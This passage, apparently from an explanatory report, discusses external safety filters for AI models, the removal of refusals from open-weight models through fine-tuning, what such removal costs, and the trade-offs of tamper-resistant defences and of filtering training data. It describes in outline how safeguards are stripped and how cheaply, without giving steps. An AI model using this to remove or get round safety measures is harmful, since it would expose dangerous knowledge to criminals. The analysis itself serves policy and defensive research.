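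Filters also make it cheaper to offer different levels of caution. If all of Fable's extra protection were in its parameters, Anthropic would have to train and maintain a second model for its vetted customers. With filters outside the model, it can mostly use the same model with different settings. The 55% fall in Fable's blocks is the best recent evidence that a developer can make such filters less of a nuisance, though the figure comes from Anthropic.

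A filter limits the harm from a model damaged by fine-tuning but doesn't repair the model, so the harm could return if the firm later moved the model to a host without a filter. Filters for dangerous subjects would also miss misleading answers. They offer no protection against a seller that deliberately removes safety behaviour from an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because the seller decides whether to use a filter. Customers with confidential data may object to any filter that lets another company inspect their requests.

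### Open-weight models that resist alteration

A defence against deliberate removal would have to be part of the open-weight model and survive attempts to train it away. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and other institutions altered all 21 leading open-weight models they tested, and concluded that current defences can't guarantee a released model's safety.

A defence might still be worthwhile if it made removal more expensive. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, which a seller with 120 customers could recover in a month under the earlier assumptions. If the cost rose to $120,000, the same seller would need 100 months, and most sellers would give up. However, once one person published the altered model, everyone else could copy it for free, so the defence would have to stop the most determined person as well as the average seller.

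A developer that builds defences against removal pays for the research and bears any loss of performance, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. It may also lose customers. A travel agency that wants to change the model's tone and teach it about bookings, for example, would choose a rival's model if the defence got in the way. A defence that protected only the model's refusals would be much easier to sell, and might also stop fine-tuning from weakening them by accident.

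Developers could also leave some dangerous material out of the original training data. Removing refusals exposes knowledge the model already has, so a model that had never learned certain facts about pathogens would have less to reveal. This approach would make the model less useful to some biologists, and it would work poorly against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix.

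Making safety behaviour harder to remove would block criminals, but it would also block safety researchers, who alter models to study what they can do, and small security firms that can't get into the developers' own programmes. It could also protect the wrong refusals, since a developer that can make refusals permanent could use the same method to keep its model from ever discussing Tiananmen Square.
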